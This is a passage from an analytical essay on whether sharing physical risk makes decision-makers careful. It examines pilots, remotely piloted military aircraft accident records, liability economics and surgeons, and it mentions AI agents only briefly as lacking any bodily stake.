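# Shared physical fate as a source of caution in pilots, surgeons and engineers, and what follows for AI agents

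## Why sharing a risk might make people careful

Shared fate means that a person making a decision would suffer the same physical harm as the other people it puts at risk. The airline pilot is the usual example, because a pilot who misjudges a landing is in the same crash as the passengers. "Skin in the game" is a broader term for any personal loss, bodily or financial, that a decision-maker suffers if the decision goes wrong. A fund manager who keeps the family savings in the fund has skin in the game, though nobody is at physical risk.

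The belief that a personal stake makes people careful is old. Hammurabi's code, from about 3,800 years ago, prescribed death for a builder whose house fell and killed its owner. Modern technology makes the belief easier to test because it lets people make dangerous decisions from a safe place, as remote pilots do from the ground. AI agents, which are AI systems that act to complete a task, often over many steps, are even less exposed to harm, because they have no body to injure and an operator can copy them or restore them from a saved state. Whether safety suffers when the stake disappears depends on how the stake made people careful.

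Passengers find it reassuring that a pilot shares their risk. A Boeing 737 pilot writing for NYCAviation (2013) describes a nervous flyer who visited the cockpit to ask whether the trip would be bumpy. The pilot replied that he had a wife and young children who were counting on him to come home, and the visitor said he felt much better. The pilot reports that this line always works on nervous flyers. The remark raised the visitor's estimate of how much the pilot wanted to live, though having a family didn't change the physical risk, since a childless pilot would die in the same crash.

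Chancey and Politowicz (2020), in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, found a similar attitude in an experiment for NASA. Each of 200 people read one of five descriptions of an air taxi. Average trust in the pilot was 68 out of 100 when the pilot sat on board and 57 when the pilot flew from the ground, and lower trust went with less willingness to use the service. A pilot on the ground also sees and feels less of the aircraft, so readers may have trusted the remote pilot less for that reason rather than because the pilot would survive a crash. Neither the anecdote nor the experiment is evidence about whether a pilot who shares the danger flies more safely.

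### Four mechanisms

There are four ways in which a shared risk could lead to safer decisions, and the airline pilot's case mixes them all.

- The incentive mechanism: people take more care because they expect to bear part of the harm. A pilot flies around a storm because the pilot would be in the wreck too.
- The selection mechanism: careless people's own accidents remove them, so those who remain are more careful. A driver who overtakes on blind bends does not stay on the road for long.
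- The sensation mechanism: being present supplies bodily cues and fear that direct attention to danger. Remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when their ground station reproduces the aircraft's motion, according to Joslin, in *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'*.
- The signal mechanism: willingness to bear a risk tells others what the decision-maker privately believes about it. A mechanic who goes up in a freshly repaired helicopter gives the crew a reason to believe in the repair.

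These mechanisms can operate separately. Incentive needs a person who foresees the harm and wants to avoid it. Selection would work even on people who never think about danger, but it improves a population over time without improving any one member's judgement. Sensation does not strictly need a risk, since the remote pilot in the moving ground station feels motion but cannot die there. A signal may change what onlookers believe without changing the decision itself.

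The theory of the signal comes from finance. In *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, Leland and Pyle (1977) considered an entrepreneur who knows how good a project is and lenders who do not. The lenders learn little from what entrepreneurs say, because every entrepreneur gains by exaggerating. Keeping a large share of the project is more credible because it ties up the entrepreneur's wealth in a single risky venture, which is a worse bargain for someone who knows the venture is poor. In their model, the market therefore values a firm more highly when the entrepreneur keeps a larger share. The drawback is that entrepreneurs hold more of their own project than they would if they could convey the truth directly.

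Sharing a bodily risk, like investing one's own money, is informative only if the insider knows something that others do not and is free to refuse. If a captain may reject an unsafe aircraft, passengers can infer from the captain's boarding that the captain believes the aircraft is safe, though that belief may be wrong. They cannot infer this from a conscript who boards under orders.

### Deterrent and filter

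Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, has made the best-known modern case for skin in the game. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) turn it into a moral rule that anyone whose action might harm others should face some damage too. They don't require the damage to be the same, so shared fate is the strictest form of their rule. A financial penalty will do if it is large enough to deter, and the maker of a cancer drug need not take it unless they are ill.

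Someone who keeps the gains from a gamble and passes on the losses will gamble too much. This is a case of what economists call moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. Taleb and Sandis think that economists have understood this incentive but missed that sharing a risk also removes bad risk-takers. They point out that a bad driver runs the same risks as everybody else on the road, and so eventually leaves the system and stops killing people. According to a footnote in their paper, a personal stake quickly deters people who knowingly hide risks, while those who are merely fooled by luck are forced out only in the long run.

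The distinction matters because deterrence cannot influence a person who sees no danger. In *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), Taleb emphasizes removal, calling skin in the game "more filter than deterrence". He writes that many bad pilots are now at the bottom of the Atlantic, and that transport became safer because the system removed such people, more than because individuals learned from their mistakes. The book gives a smaller role to learning through pain, which is closer to the sensation mechanism.

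Fatal crashes remove careless pilots, but some simple arithmetic suggests that how well they do so depends heavily on how common crashes are. Suppose that a careless pilot has a fatal accident once in 100,000 flights and a careful one once in a million. After a career of 10,000 flights, about 90 per cent of the careless pilots would still be alive, compared with 99 per cent of the careful ones. Each fatal crash may also have killed a planeload of passengers. Where accidents are frequent, as in motorcycling, careless people are removed much sooner. Where accidents are rare, an examiner who withdraws licences could remove careless pilots more effectively. This would work even if pilots were not physically at risk, but somebody would have to spot the carelessness before the crash.

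### Why rare disasters hide the risk

That is difficult, for the same reason that the filter is slow: nearly all careless pilots have spotless records. Taleb and Sandis work the problem out for money. Let a manager receive a fraction γ of the profit in each good period until the first large loss ends the arrangement. If F is the probability of a good period and E the average profit in one, the manager can expect to collect roughly

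γ · E · F/(1 − F),

where F/(1 − F) is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. The size of the loss appears nowhere in the expression. A manager can therefore raise this sum by making losses rarer and larger, even if the investors are worse off on average.

A hypothetical investment strategy earns $1 million in 99 months out of 100 and loses $200 million in the other. On average, it loses slightly more than $1 million a month. A manager who takes a fifth of the profits can still expect to collect almost $20 million before the first losing month, and until then investors see only gains.

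Averages of past results don't help much either. Taleb and Sandis calculate that when losses follow the very uneven pattern popularly called "eighty-twenty", more than 90 per cent of results are better than the true average. A dangerous policy therefore produces a clean record most of the time. Good results also attract more money. Taleb and Sandis cite IndyMac, an American lender that failed in the subprime mortgage crisis, as a firm whose risks kept growing for as long as no losses appeared.

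It is hard to write a contract that filters out unskilled portfolio managers. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) show that postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not stop these managers from collecting fees meant for skilled ones. In another version of the paper, they find that the problem remains substantial even with outright penalties for poor performance. These results make it hard to rely on a financial stake to do everything Taleb asks of it. A pilot's stake is harder to game, because a pilot cannot postpone their own death in a crash or pass it on to taxpayers. Shared fate ought therefore to restrain a pilot who knows about a danger, starting with the first flight, but it exposes a pilot who doesn't know about the danger only when the aircraft crashes.

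Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, because when nobody can enforce a personal stake, they propose changing the system so that errors have smaller consequences. An economic model of accidents shows more precisely when something else can replace a stake.

### The economics of care

The standard version appears in a survey by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A person who might injure others spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further precaution helps less than the one before. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

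x + p(x)·h.

An injurer who never pays for the harm considers only the cost of taking care, and so takes none. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for all the harm regardless of fault. The injurer then faces the same total as society, the cost of care plus the harm, and chooses the best level of care. A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only after falling short of a standard of care, leads to the same level, provided the court can observe how much care the injurer took.

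Courts often cannot observe how much care someone took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to check and a negligence rule does not, because under strict liability the driver pays for the harm however it came about. Shared physical risk has a similar effect, since a crash harms the pilot whether or not an inspector could have noticed the lapse that caused it, and much of what a pilot does in a cockpit is just as hard to observe.

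Liability fails to make people careful enough when they have too little to lose. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986) analysed how they behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. Under strict liability, people with assets below some threshold take no care, while those above it take more care as their assets grow. Limited assets can also lead people to undertake activities that are too dangerous. A utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it could never pay more than the $100 million.

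Insurance helps with one of these problems and may worsen the other. A fully insured utility pays for the expected damage through its premium, which discourages it from building a plant that is not worth the danger. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, training them well no longer lowers the premium, and Shavell concludes that the utility has less reason to do it. This is another example of moral hazard, a term that comes from insurance.

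A pilot carrying 300 passengers stakes everything they have, but that is only one of the 301 lives a crash could take. In this respect the pilot resembles a judgment-proof injurer, whose assets are too small to cover the harm they might cause.

### A worked example

A simple formula for the accident risk shows how much this matters. Suppose that without any care the probability of a fatal crash on a flight is p0, and that x units of care reduce it to p0·e^(−kx), where k measures how effective the care is. Each unit costs the decision-maker c. Let S be the harm that the decision-maker counts, in lives. The person then chooses x to minimise

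c·x + p0·e^(−kx)·S.

One more unit of care costs c and lowers the expected harm at a rate of k times the remaining risk times S. The person stops adding care when the two are equal, which leaves an accident probability of

c/(kS).

If S is below c/(k·p0), even the first unit of care is not worth its cost, so the person takes none, like Shavell's injurer with very low assets.

Let k = 1, so that each unit of care cuts the remaining risk by about 63 per cent. Let p0 = 0.001 and c = 0.000001 lives, so that the decision-maker finds a unit of care as burdensome as a one-in-a-million chance of death. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real airline.

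| Whose lives the decision-maker counts | S | Units of care | Remaining risk per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only the pilot's own | 1 | 6.9 | 1 in 1 million |
| 300 passengers, with the decision-maker on the ground | 300 | 12.6 | 3.33 in 1 billion |
| The pilot's own and 300 passengers | 301 | 12.6 | 3.32 in 1 billion |

A pilot who cares only about their own survival makes the flight a thousand times safer than an indifferent pilot does. But the selfish pilot still stops taking precautions far too early, leaving the risk about 300 times as high as a pilot who counts everybody on board would, because the last few precautions are a nuisance that adds almost nothing to their own safety.

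The third row is the important one for any decision-maker who is out of danger. To see why, split the harm that a person counts into two parts:

S = s + λN.

Here s is the person's own stake, N is the number of other people at risk, and λ is the weight the person gives each of them. Someone on the ground has s = 0. If they value each passenger's life as much as their own (λ = 1), S is 300, compared with 301 for a pilot on board who does the same, so the two take almost the same care. To match a pilot who cares only about their own life, the person on the ground needs a λ of only 1/300.

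On the incentive mechanism alone, shared fate is a substitute for concern for others, so it matters most when that concern is weak or when few others are at risk. If λ is zero, putting the decision-maker on board changes the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If λ is 0.01, it raises S from 3 to 4 and lowers the risk by a quarter. With a single passenger instead of 300, even a decision-maker who values that passenger's life as much as their own doubles S by getting in, which halves the risk.

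### How much weight people give to others

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether λ is close to 1 in practice. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reviews experiments in which people weighed money for themselves against electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. The model that best described their choices used separate weights for harm to oneself and harm to the stranger, which is some support for treating s and λ as different quantities.

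*The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* reports that people chose the sure option over the gamble more often when a stranger's pain was at stake than when their own was, which looks like extra caution on behalf of others. But in *Gambling on others' health*, which covers choices about disease during the COVID-19 pandemic, respondents preferred cheaper options for strangers, and often did nothing for them, when protection cost the respondents something. When it cost nothing, they took the same risks for strangers as for themselves. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* also summarises earlier research suggesting that people value their own lives and those of relatives above the lives of strangers, although those studies had not directly compared sacrificing a stranger with sacrificing oneself.

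The pandemic result is the closest to the accident model, in which taking care is always a burden to the decision-maker. It suggests that λ is likely to fall when precautions are tedious or expensive. Still, survey answers and small shocks are very different from decisions in a cockpit, and even a λ well below 1 gives a large total when multiplied by 300 people.

### What the model leaves out

The formula describes only the incentives of a decision-maker who knows the odds. Suppose a selfish pilot believes p0 is one in a million when it is really one in 1,000. The first unit of care then seems worth no more than the effort it takes, so the pilot takes none and flies with the full risk of one in 1,000, with their own life also at stake. Errors this large do occur. Taleb and Sandis remark that small mistakes in calibrating a model, like those made about the Fukushima nuclear plant, can mean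 that a supposed probability of one in a million is really one in 50.

When people are overconfident, a larger stake may go with more danger. Taleb and Sandis concede that some chief executives put an unusually large part of their wealth into their own companies because they are too sure of themselves, and end up taking more risk. They answer that such people are also more likely to ruin themselves, but this filters them out only after a delay. Overconfidence also makes a boss's heavy investment a less reliable signal, because an outsider cannot tell whether it reflects inside knowledge or misplaced confidence.

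The worked example also leaves out differences in skill, since it assumes everybody gets the same benefit from a unit of care. A less able pilot, for whom k is 0.5 instead of 1 and who counts only their own life, puts in 12.4 units of care instead of 6.9 and still leaves twice the risk, 2 in a million. Fear of death makes this pilot work harder but doesn't make them good at the job, so an airline that wants a higher k has to get it through training or hiring.

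## Pilots in the aircraft and pilots on the ground

Remotely piloted aircraft are the closest thing to a test of the intuition about airline pilots, because a human pilot still flies the aircraft but does so from the ground and doesn't share its fate. The US Air Force has the longest record with large ones, especially the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone with a 66-foot wingspan that entered service in 2007. A pilot and a sensor operator control it by radio, through a satellite when it is far away. A crash costs the Air Force millions of dollars but cannot hurt the crew. If shared fate does much to keep pilots careful, remote crews should crash more often than crews on board.

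Remotely piloted aircraft have crashed more often than aircraft with a pilot on board, and far more often in the early years. It is much harder to show that this is because their pilots are not at physical risk in a crash.

### Do remote pilots accept more risk?

Joslin, an associate professor of aeronautics, argues that accident reports reveal a "laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots, which led to needlessly risky manoeuvres. He quotes crews from American military accidents. One crew member complains that the aircraft is climbing "like a pig" and soon afterwards remarks, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." Another, whose aircraft is in cloud, says the crew isn't sure what it is doing, and then reports that it has crashed.

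These people don't sound frightened, and they had no reason to be. But sounding flippant during a crash is weak evidence about the decisions that led to it. Joslin chose the transcripts to illustrate the attitude and does not compare them with recordings from crewed aircraft. Two of his three examples also come from crews who had lost track of what their aircraft was doing, which suggests poor information at least as much as indifference.

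Other remote crews have tried hard to save their aircraft. In August 2025, an MQ-9's engine failed on the way back from a mission in the Middle East. Task & Purpose reports that the crew worked for more than seven minutes to keep the aircraft in the air, and that the pilot guided it without power to a forced landing. The crew were in South Dakota and never in danger, so something other than fear for their own lives made them try.

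Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, ends his review *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* with a list of unanswered questions, including whether the lack of shared fate affects pilots' decisions. He also explains why a remote pilot should make some decisions differently. When a conventional aircraft's engine fails, the pilot looks for a landing that the occupants will survive, even if it wrecks the aircraft. An empty aircraft endangers only people on the ground and in other aircraft, so the best choice may be to crash it on purpose in a deserted place. NASA identified more than 280 possible emergency landing sites before it sent a remotely piloted aircraft to watch wildfires in 2007.

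This complicates any comparison of accident rates. In the earlier formula S = s + λN, moving a Reaper's pilot to the ground reduces the pilot's own stake, s, to zero. But N, the number of other people at risk, is also small, because the aircraft carries no passengers or other crew. A remote pilot who valued strangers' lives as much as their own would still have less reason to take care than the pilot of a full aircraft, and would be right to take less. We should therefore expect some extra losses among empty aircraft even if their pilots are conscientious. To isolate the effect of the pilot's own stake, we would need remotely piloted aircraft with passengers on board, and the ones Joslin has in mind are still at the planning stage.

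### The accident record

Hobbs cites earlier research that found that in the early 2000s some types of remotely piloted aircraft had accidents at 30 to 300 times the rate of general aviation (private flying and small commercial operators, but not the airlines). The US Army later reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for its crewed ones, and acknowledged that its units were not reporting many of the drone accidents.

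Hobbs points out that counts of destroyed aircraft are more reliable, because a wreck is hard to overlook and needs no definition. In 2015 the Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9s in accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rate for its crewed aircraft was 0.41, about a tenth as high. The MQ-9's loss rate had been markedly higher in earlier years.

The gap has since narrowed on some measures. The Air Force's worst mishaps, called "Class A", are those that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost more than a set sum ($2.5 million in 2023). In fiscal year 2023, uncrewed aircraft had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and crewed aircraft had 1.18 (Air Force Times, 2024). It was a bad year for both, and although the uncrewed rate was the highest since 2016, it was still only about two and a half times the crewed rate.

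Class B mishaps, which are less severe and cost at least $600,000, were by contrast more common in crewed aircraft, at 1.95 per 100,000 hours compared with 0.23 for uncrewed ones. Adding the two classes gives nearly equal rates, 3.13 for crewed aircraft and 3.14 for uncrewed. On these numbers, remote crews did not have serious mishaps more often, but the ones they had were usually Class A. Aircraft prices explain some of this, because damage that easily passes $600,000 on an expensive fighter may fall below the threshold on a cheaper drone. The totals may therefore be nearly equal partly by luck.

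The Air Force still lost uncrewed aircraft at a much higher rate than crewed ones. It lost ten aircraft in that fiscal year, or 0.58 per 100,000 hours, and six of them were MQ-9s. It had nine uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2023, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), a Military.com article. If both sources cover the same twelve months, these figures imply about 310,000 uncrewed flying hours and 1.4 million crewed ones, with losses of about 1.9 uncrewed and 0.3 crewed aircraft per 100,000 hours. The uncrewed rate is roughly half the MQ-9's 2015 rate, but still six or seven times the crewed rate.

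The counts since then are lower, with seven uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2024 and three in 2025 by August. These numbers are too small for one year to prove much. The Air Force had three such mishaps in 2018 and six in each of the next three years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that 2025 had the fewest Class A mishaps in a decade across the whole service, crewed and uncrewed. Preliminary figures to late May 2026 gave the lowest rate since at least 2020. By then the Air Force had also lost 14 aircraft in 2026, a year that included the war in Iran.

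### What else differs

The aircraft themselves account for part of the gap. Hobbs mentions uncertified parts and a lack of backup systems. The MQ-9 has a single engine, so a mechanical fault can bring it down whatever the pilot does. In December 2024 one fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came loose from the engine. The manufacturer thought the cause was probably a failed retaining ring, a part with a history of excessive wear. A pilot on board would have been terrified but could not have restored the thrust.

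Remote pilots also know less about what is happening to the aircraft. They can't hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and a camera may give them only a narrow view. Shortly before one crash, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was upside down. Another pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about a stuck throttle that went unnoticed until the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past its assigned altitude. The pilot said that in a conventional aircraft, you can feel it level off.

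A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft. With a satellite link, the pilot may wait a second or more to see the result. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can spoil tasks that need continuous correction. Ground stations can also cause errors. One pilot who meant to lower the landing gear shut down the engine because the two controls were next to each other. The Air Force had first bought the MQ-1 Predator, the MQ-9's predecessor, as a technology demonstration and then hurried it into service, which affected the design of the ground station and the early training.

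Commanders also choose different missions for drones. Task & Purpose reports that the United States still uses MQ-9s in place of crewed aircraft for safety and cost reasons, and Air Force Times notes that people often see drones as more dispensable. The official accident statistics exclude aircraft that an enemy shoots down, but weather or distance can also make a mission dangerous. Taking people out of the aircraft leads commanders to accept more risk because they have fewer other people to lose. Their own stake is the same as before, since they were not on board the crewed aircraft either.

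### Comparing aircraft of the same age

New aircraft types crash more than old ones, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each type has flown. Between 2001 and 2005 the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. But by the end of 2005 the Predator fleet had flown only about 141,000 hours, while the A-10 fleet had flown more than four million. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, therefore compared the MQ-9 with six crewed types by calculating each type's Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours from its first flights up to the same total of flying hours.

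| Total hours flown | MQ-9 | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

At about 1.14 million flight hours, the MQ-9 had a much better safety record than the F-16 and a slightly better one than the F-15 and A-10. Only the F-22 had a better record than the MQ-9 at every point where the two could be compared. Jaussi and Hoffmann conclude that crews can operate an aircraft like the MQ-9 about as safely as a very sophisticated crewed one.

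The table matches the aircraft by experience but not by period. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, and the Air Force as a whole has become safer since. The MQ-9 benefited from thirty years of improvements in engines and training methods. Jaussi and Hoffmann accept this criticism for those three types but reply that it does not apply to the F-22, which passed 100,000 hours in 2011, a year after the MQ-9. That is true, but the F-22 also has a better record than the MQ-9.

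Their statistical test cannot settle the matter either. They used a chi-square test, which takes the difference between the two aircraft's rates at each point, squares it, divides by the rate of the lower aircraft and adds up the results. A total above a certain threshold counts as a significant difference. The test assumes that the points are independent, but each rate in the table also includes the mishaps counted in the rates above it. Many mishaps in a type's first 100,000 hours therefore raise all its later rates.

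A second problem is that Jaussi and Hoffmann applied a chi-square test, which is meant for counts, to rates, so the result depends on the unit. If every rate in the table doubles, the chi-square total doubles too, but the threshold for significance stays the same. In the comparison with the B-1, the total was 9.42 and the threshold 9.49, so the difference was not significant. If they had calculated mishaps per 101,000 hours instead of per 100,000, the total would have been about 9.51 and the difference significant. Jaussi and Hoffmann do say that they used the test to describe the comparisons and not to draw statistical conclusions, and their results are best read that way.

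A simpler check is to convert the rates back into numbers of mishaps. At 1.14 million hours, the MQ-9 had had about 40 Class A mishaps, the F-16 about 77, and the F-15 and A-10 about 44 each. If accidents happen at random, the difference between two counts will typically vary by about the square root of their sum. That is about 11 for the MQ-9 and the F-16, so their gap of 37 is hard to attribute to chance. The MQ-9's gap of 4 with the F-15 and the A-10 could easily be chance, since the typical variation there is about 9.

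The counts also show when the mishaps happened, which the cumulative rates do not. Over the last 630,000 hours in the table, the MQ-9 had about 3.0 mishaps per 100,000 hours, compared with about 2.5 for the A-10 and 2.1 for the F-15, so the MQ-9's better overall record than those two came from its early years. The MQ-9 did worse than the F-22 in the first 100,000 hours, with about 12 mishaps to the F-22's 6, but better over the next 125,000 hours, with about 3 to the F-22's 7. These numbers are small, so neither pattern is firm.

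The crewed aircraft in the table also differ from an airliner in having ejection seats. The Air Force lost three crewed jets in fiscal 2023, and all three pilots ejected safely. A fighter pilot still has a great deal to fear from a crash, but does not share the aircraft's fate as fully as an airline pilot does. So comparing these pilots with pilots on the ground tests the effect of removing only part of the risk that passengers expect an airline pilot to share.

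These corrections show that the old ratio of 30 to 300 exaggerates the effect of moving the pilot to the ground, because it compared new, cheaply built military aircraft with established civilian ones. The later figures are compatible with removing the pilot's physical risk having a moderate effect or none.

### The mistakes remote pilots make

A pilot who does not fear a crash might fly into bad weather or skip a check, but would have no particular reason to handle the controls less skilfully. Poor decisions should therefore make up a larger share of errors when pilots fly remotely than when they are on board.

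Jaussi and Hoffmann reviewed three studies of errors by MQ-1 and MQ-9 crews. In all three, skill errors were the most common, followed by decision errors and then perception errors. A study of more than 16,000 accidents to crewed aircraft found the same order. For some other types of uncrewed aircraft, however, judgement errors outnumbered skill errors. A ranking is also a coarse measure, because poor decisions could become much more common without moving up a place.

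Some crashes fit the sensation mechanism much better than the incentive one. On 7 June 2016, during a training flight in Nevada, the crew that handles take-offs handed control of an MQ-9 to the crew that flies the mission. The aircraft was at 8,500 feet, and the new crew did not realise that the autopilot had a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. When they engaged it, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that disconnected both the autopilot and the automatic protection against stalling. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and stops producing enough lift.

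The pilot reduced power and went back to the handover checklist without lowering the nose enough. The pilot did not notice the ground station's visible and audible stall warnings. The sensor operator recognised the stall and said so. The pilot then added power but did not follow the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground.

Someone who learns to fly in a cockpit comes to sense an approaching stall from the motion of the aircraft, the sound of the air and the vibration of the engine. In the United States, pilots must show knowledge of these signs to get a licence. The Nevada pilot had none of these signs. Fear might have made the pilot concentrate, but the pilot did not know there was any danger.

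### The Predator lost near Kandahar

The loss of an MQ-1 Predator near Kandahar on 29 March 2013 is a better candidate for the incentive mechanism, because the crew knew about the danger and chose to stay. Jaussi and Hoffmann reconstruct the flight from the Air Force's investigation. A crew at the Afghan airfield launched the aircraft and handed control by satellite to a crew in Fargo, North Dakota. The forecast included showers, a few thunderstorms and light icing.

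The times below are in Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 08:00 | A weather technician warns of an approaching front and recommends leaving the area at 10:00 |
| 09:45 | A base that expects an imminent attack asks for the aircraft's support |
| Soon afterwards | The crew and the technician agree to stay up to 30 minutes longer, until 10:30 at the latest |
| 09:56 | Lightning strikes the ground within 10 nautical miles of the aircraft |
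| 10:28 | The crew begins to leave |
| 10:35 | The aircraft enters cloud |
| 10:39 | The data link stops |

Radar then showed the aircraft out of control, in a stall or a spin. The investigating board concluded that lightning had damaged its electrical circuits.

Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have agreed to stay because a crash in bad weather could not hurt them. The crew's behavior after the lightning at 09:56 supports this reading more than the original agreement does, because they then knew the storm had come close and still used nearly all of the extra half hour. People sitting in the aircraft might well have reconsidered.

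The main reason to doubt it is that people at the base expected an attack within minutes, and the aircraft could watch over them and carried missiles. A crew that weighed an empty drone against the lives of soldiers had good reason to stay, while a crew that cared only about itself would have had no reason to prolong the mission. On this view, having no physical stake made the crew more useful to the people they were protecting. If the pilot had been on board, s would have been large and the pilot might have left the base earlier because of it. The crew also did not decide alone, since the weather technician agreed to the new time.

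The board found no evidence that human factors had contributed. That finding counts against the suggestion, but less than it seems to, because the board used a standard military checklist of human errors, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Joslin points out makes no direct allowance for shared fate. An investigator could still have recorded such an influence under another heading. Jaussi and Hoffmann mention the organisation's climate and "invulnerability", one of five hazardous attitudes that American aviation authorities warn pilots about. The board used neither heading. Kandahar therefore illustrates how a missing stake could influence a decision, but it is not evidence that it did.

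### Adding motion to the ground station

Unlike accident records, experiments can separate the mechanisms. Several researchers have mounted a remote pilot's station on a platform that moves as the aircraft does, which is called motion cueing. Joslin reports that the motion makes pilots manoeuvre less aggressively, and describes what they feel as a "shared fate sensation". To create a "virtual shared fate", Joslin proposes adding vibration, engine noise, the smell of smoke, glare and virtual-reality headsets.

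Pilots in an aircraft risk death and also feel the aircraft move. Remote flying removes both, so comparing it with crewed flying cannot separate their effects. Experiments with a moving platform change what pilots sense but not their risk of death, so if their flying changes, the expectation of death cannot be the cause.

Pilots might fly more gently on a moving platform for several reasons. They can feel how hard the aircraft is turning, which they might otherwise misjudge. A violent turn is also physically unpleasant, though nothing like a crash. Or the motion might make the danger feel real to pilots who know they are safe. Only the last reason resembles what Joslin means by shared fate.

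An experiment could distinguish these two explanations. One group of pilots might get the same information from an instrument, without any motion, while another feels realistic motion too mild to be uncomfortable. If the instrument alone made pilots fly more gently, they had lacked information. If only realistic motion did, the feeling of being in the aircraft would matter in itself.

Gentle flying is not always safe either, because a pilot may need to turn hard to avoid a collision. So the results give some support to the sensation mechanism but do not establish that motion prevents accidents. They do suggest a remedy that doesn't require putting the pilot back on board, because an engineer can supply the sensation without the danger.

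### Passengers and single-pilot airliners

Joslin reports that numerous surveys have found people reluctant to fly in any type of aircraft without a pilot on board. Similarly, Chancey and Politowicz measured lower trust in remote pilots in their air-taxi experiment. Joslin adds that the public may not recognise or fully understand the idea of shared fate, so the reluctance may have other causes, such as a fear that the radio link will fail.

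The risk of dying in a crash does not deter a pilot who wants to die, as in the Germanwings suicide crash. Joslin names malicious acts of this kind as the one exception to passengers' reluctance.

The question has become practical because aircraft makers and airlines are interested in flying large airliners with one pilot instead of two. In one version, a second pilot on the ground would stand by for one or more aircraft and step in mainly in an emergency, for example if the pilot on board lost consciousness. The ground pilot, who could not be hurt, would then make the decisions for everybody on the aircraft. Joslin thinks regulators should take this into account when they select, train and license such pilots.

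The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union that Joslin cites, is mainly concerned with what a remote pilot can sense and know. In a white paper on single-pilot operations, the union argued that a remote pilot would lack the full situational awareness of a pilot on board, meaning an accurate grasp of what the aircraft is doing and what is about to happen to it. This objection would hold even if the remote pilot were certain to die in a crash. Joslin, not the union, raises the question of the pilot's own physical risk.

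The union's emphasis seems right. Unlike an empty Reaper, an airliner may carry 300 passengers, and the earlier worked example showed that when N is this large, even slight concern for each passenger can make up for the pilot having no physical stake. But that concern would not help a ground pilot notice a fire they could not smell.

Making a ground pilot responsible for several aircraft at once could cause more trouble than the pilot's lack of physical risk. A ground pilot watching several aircraft may know very little about the one that suddenly needs help, whereas a pilot on board has only one to think about. Handovers are already a weak point in remote flying, as the Nevada crash showed, and a handover to this pilot would happen during an emergency, possibly with nobody conscious in the cockpit to explain what had gone wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration said in 2013 that no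 pilot would control more than one remotely piloted aircraft at a time in civil airspace. An airline that had its ground pilots cover several aircraft would give up that safeguard on passenger flights.

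## Surgeons, who do not share the patient's fate

People trust surgeons with their lives, although a patient's death does the surgeon no physical harm. A pilot who causes a fatal crash usually dies in it, but a surgeon who makes a fatal mistake survives and could repeat it. Surgeons' caution must therefore come from something other than fear of dying with their patients.

Surgeons do have other things to lose. A slip with a needle or scalpel can infect them with hepatitis or HIV from the patient's blood, and long operations in awkward postures can leave them in pain. If an operation goes badly, the patient or the family may sue, and other doctors may stop referring patients to them. A patient's death can also cause the surgeon lasting distress.

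The bodily risks do little to protect the patient, because they don't depend on how the patient fares. A surgeon can catch hepatitis during an operation that cures the patient, or remain unhurt when the patient dies. Sometimes the surgeon's interests conflict with the patient's. One surgeon interviewed for *Using an intervention mapping approach to develop prevention and rehabilitation strategies*, a study of pain among surgeons, said she would never break off an operation because "I can't simply walk away from her." She had a physical reason to stop, but carried on out of concern for the patient.

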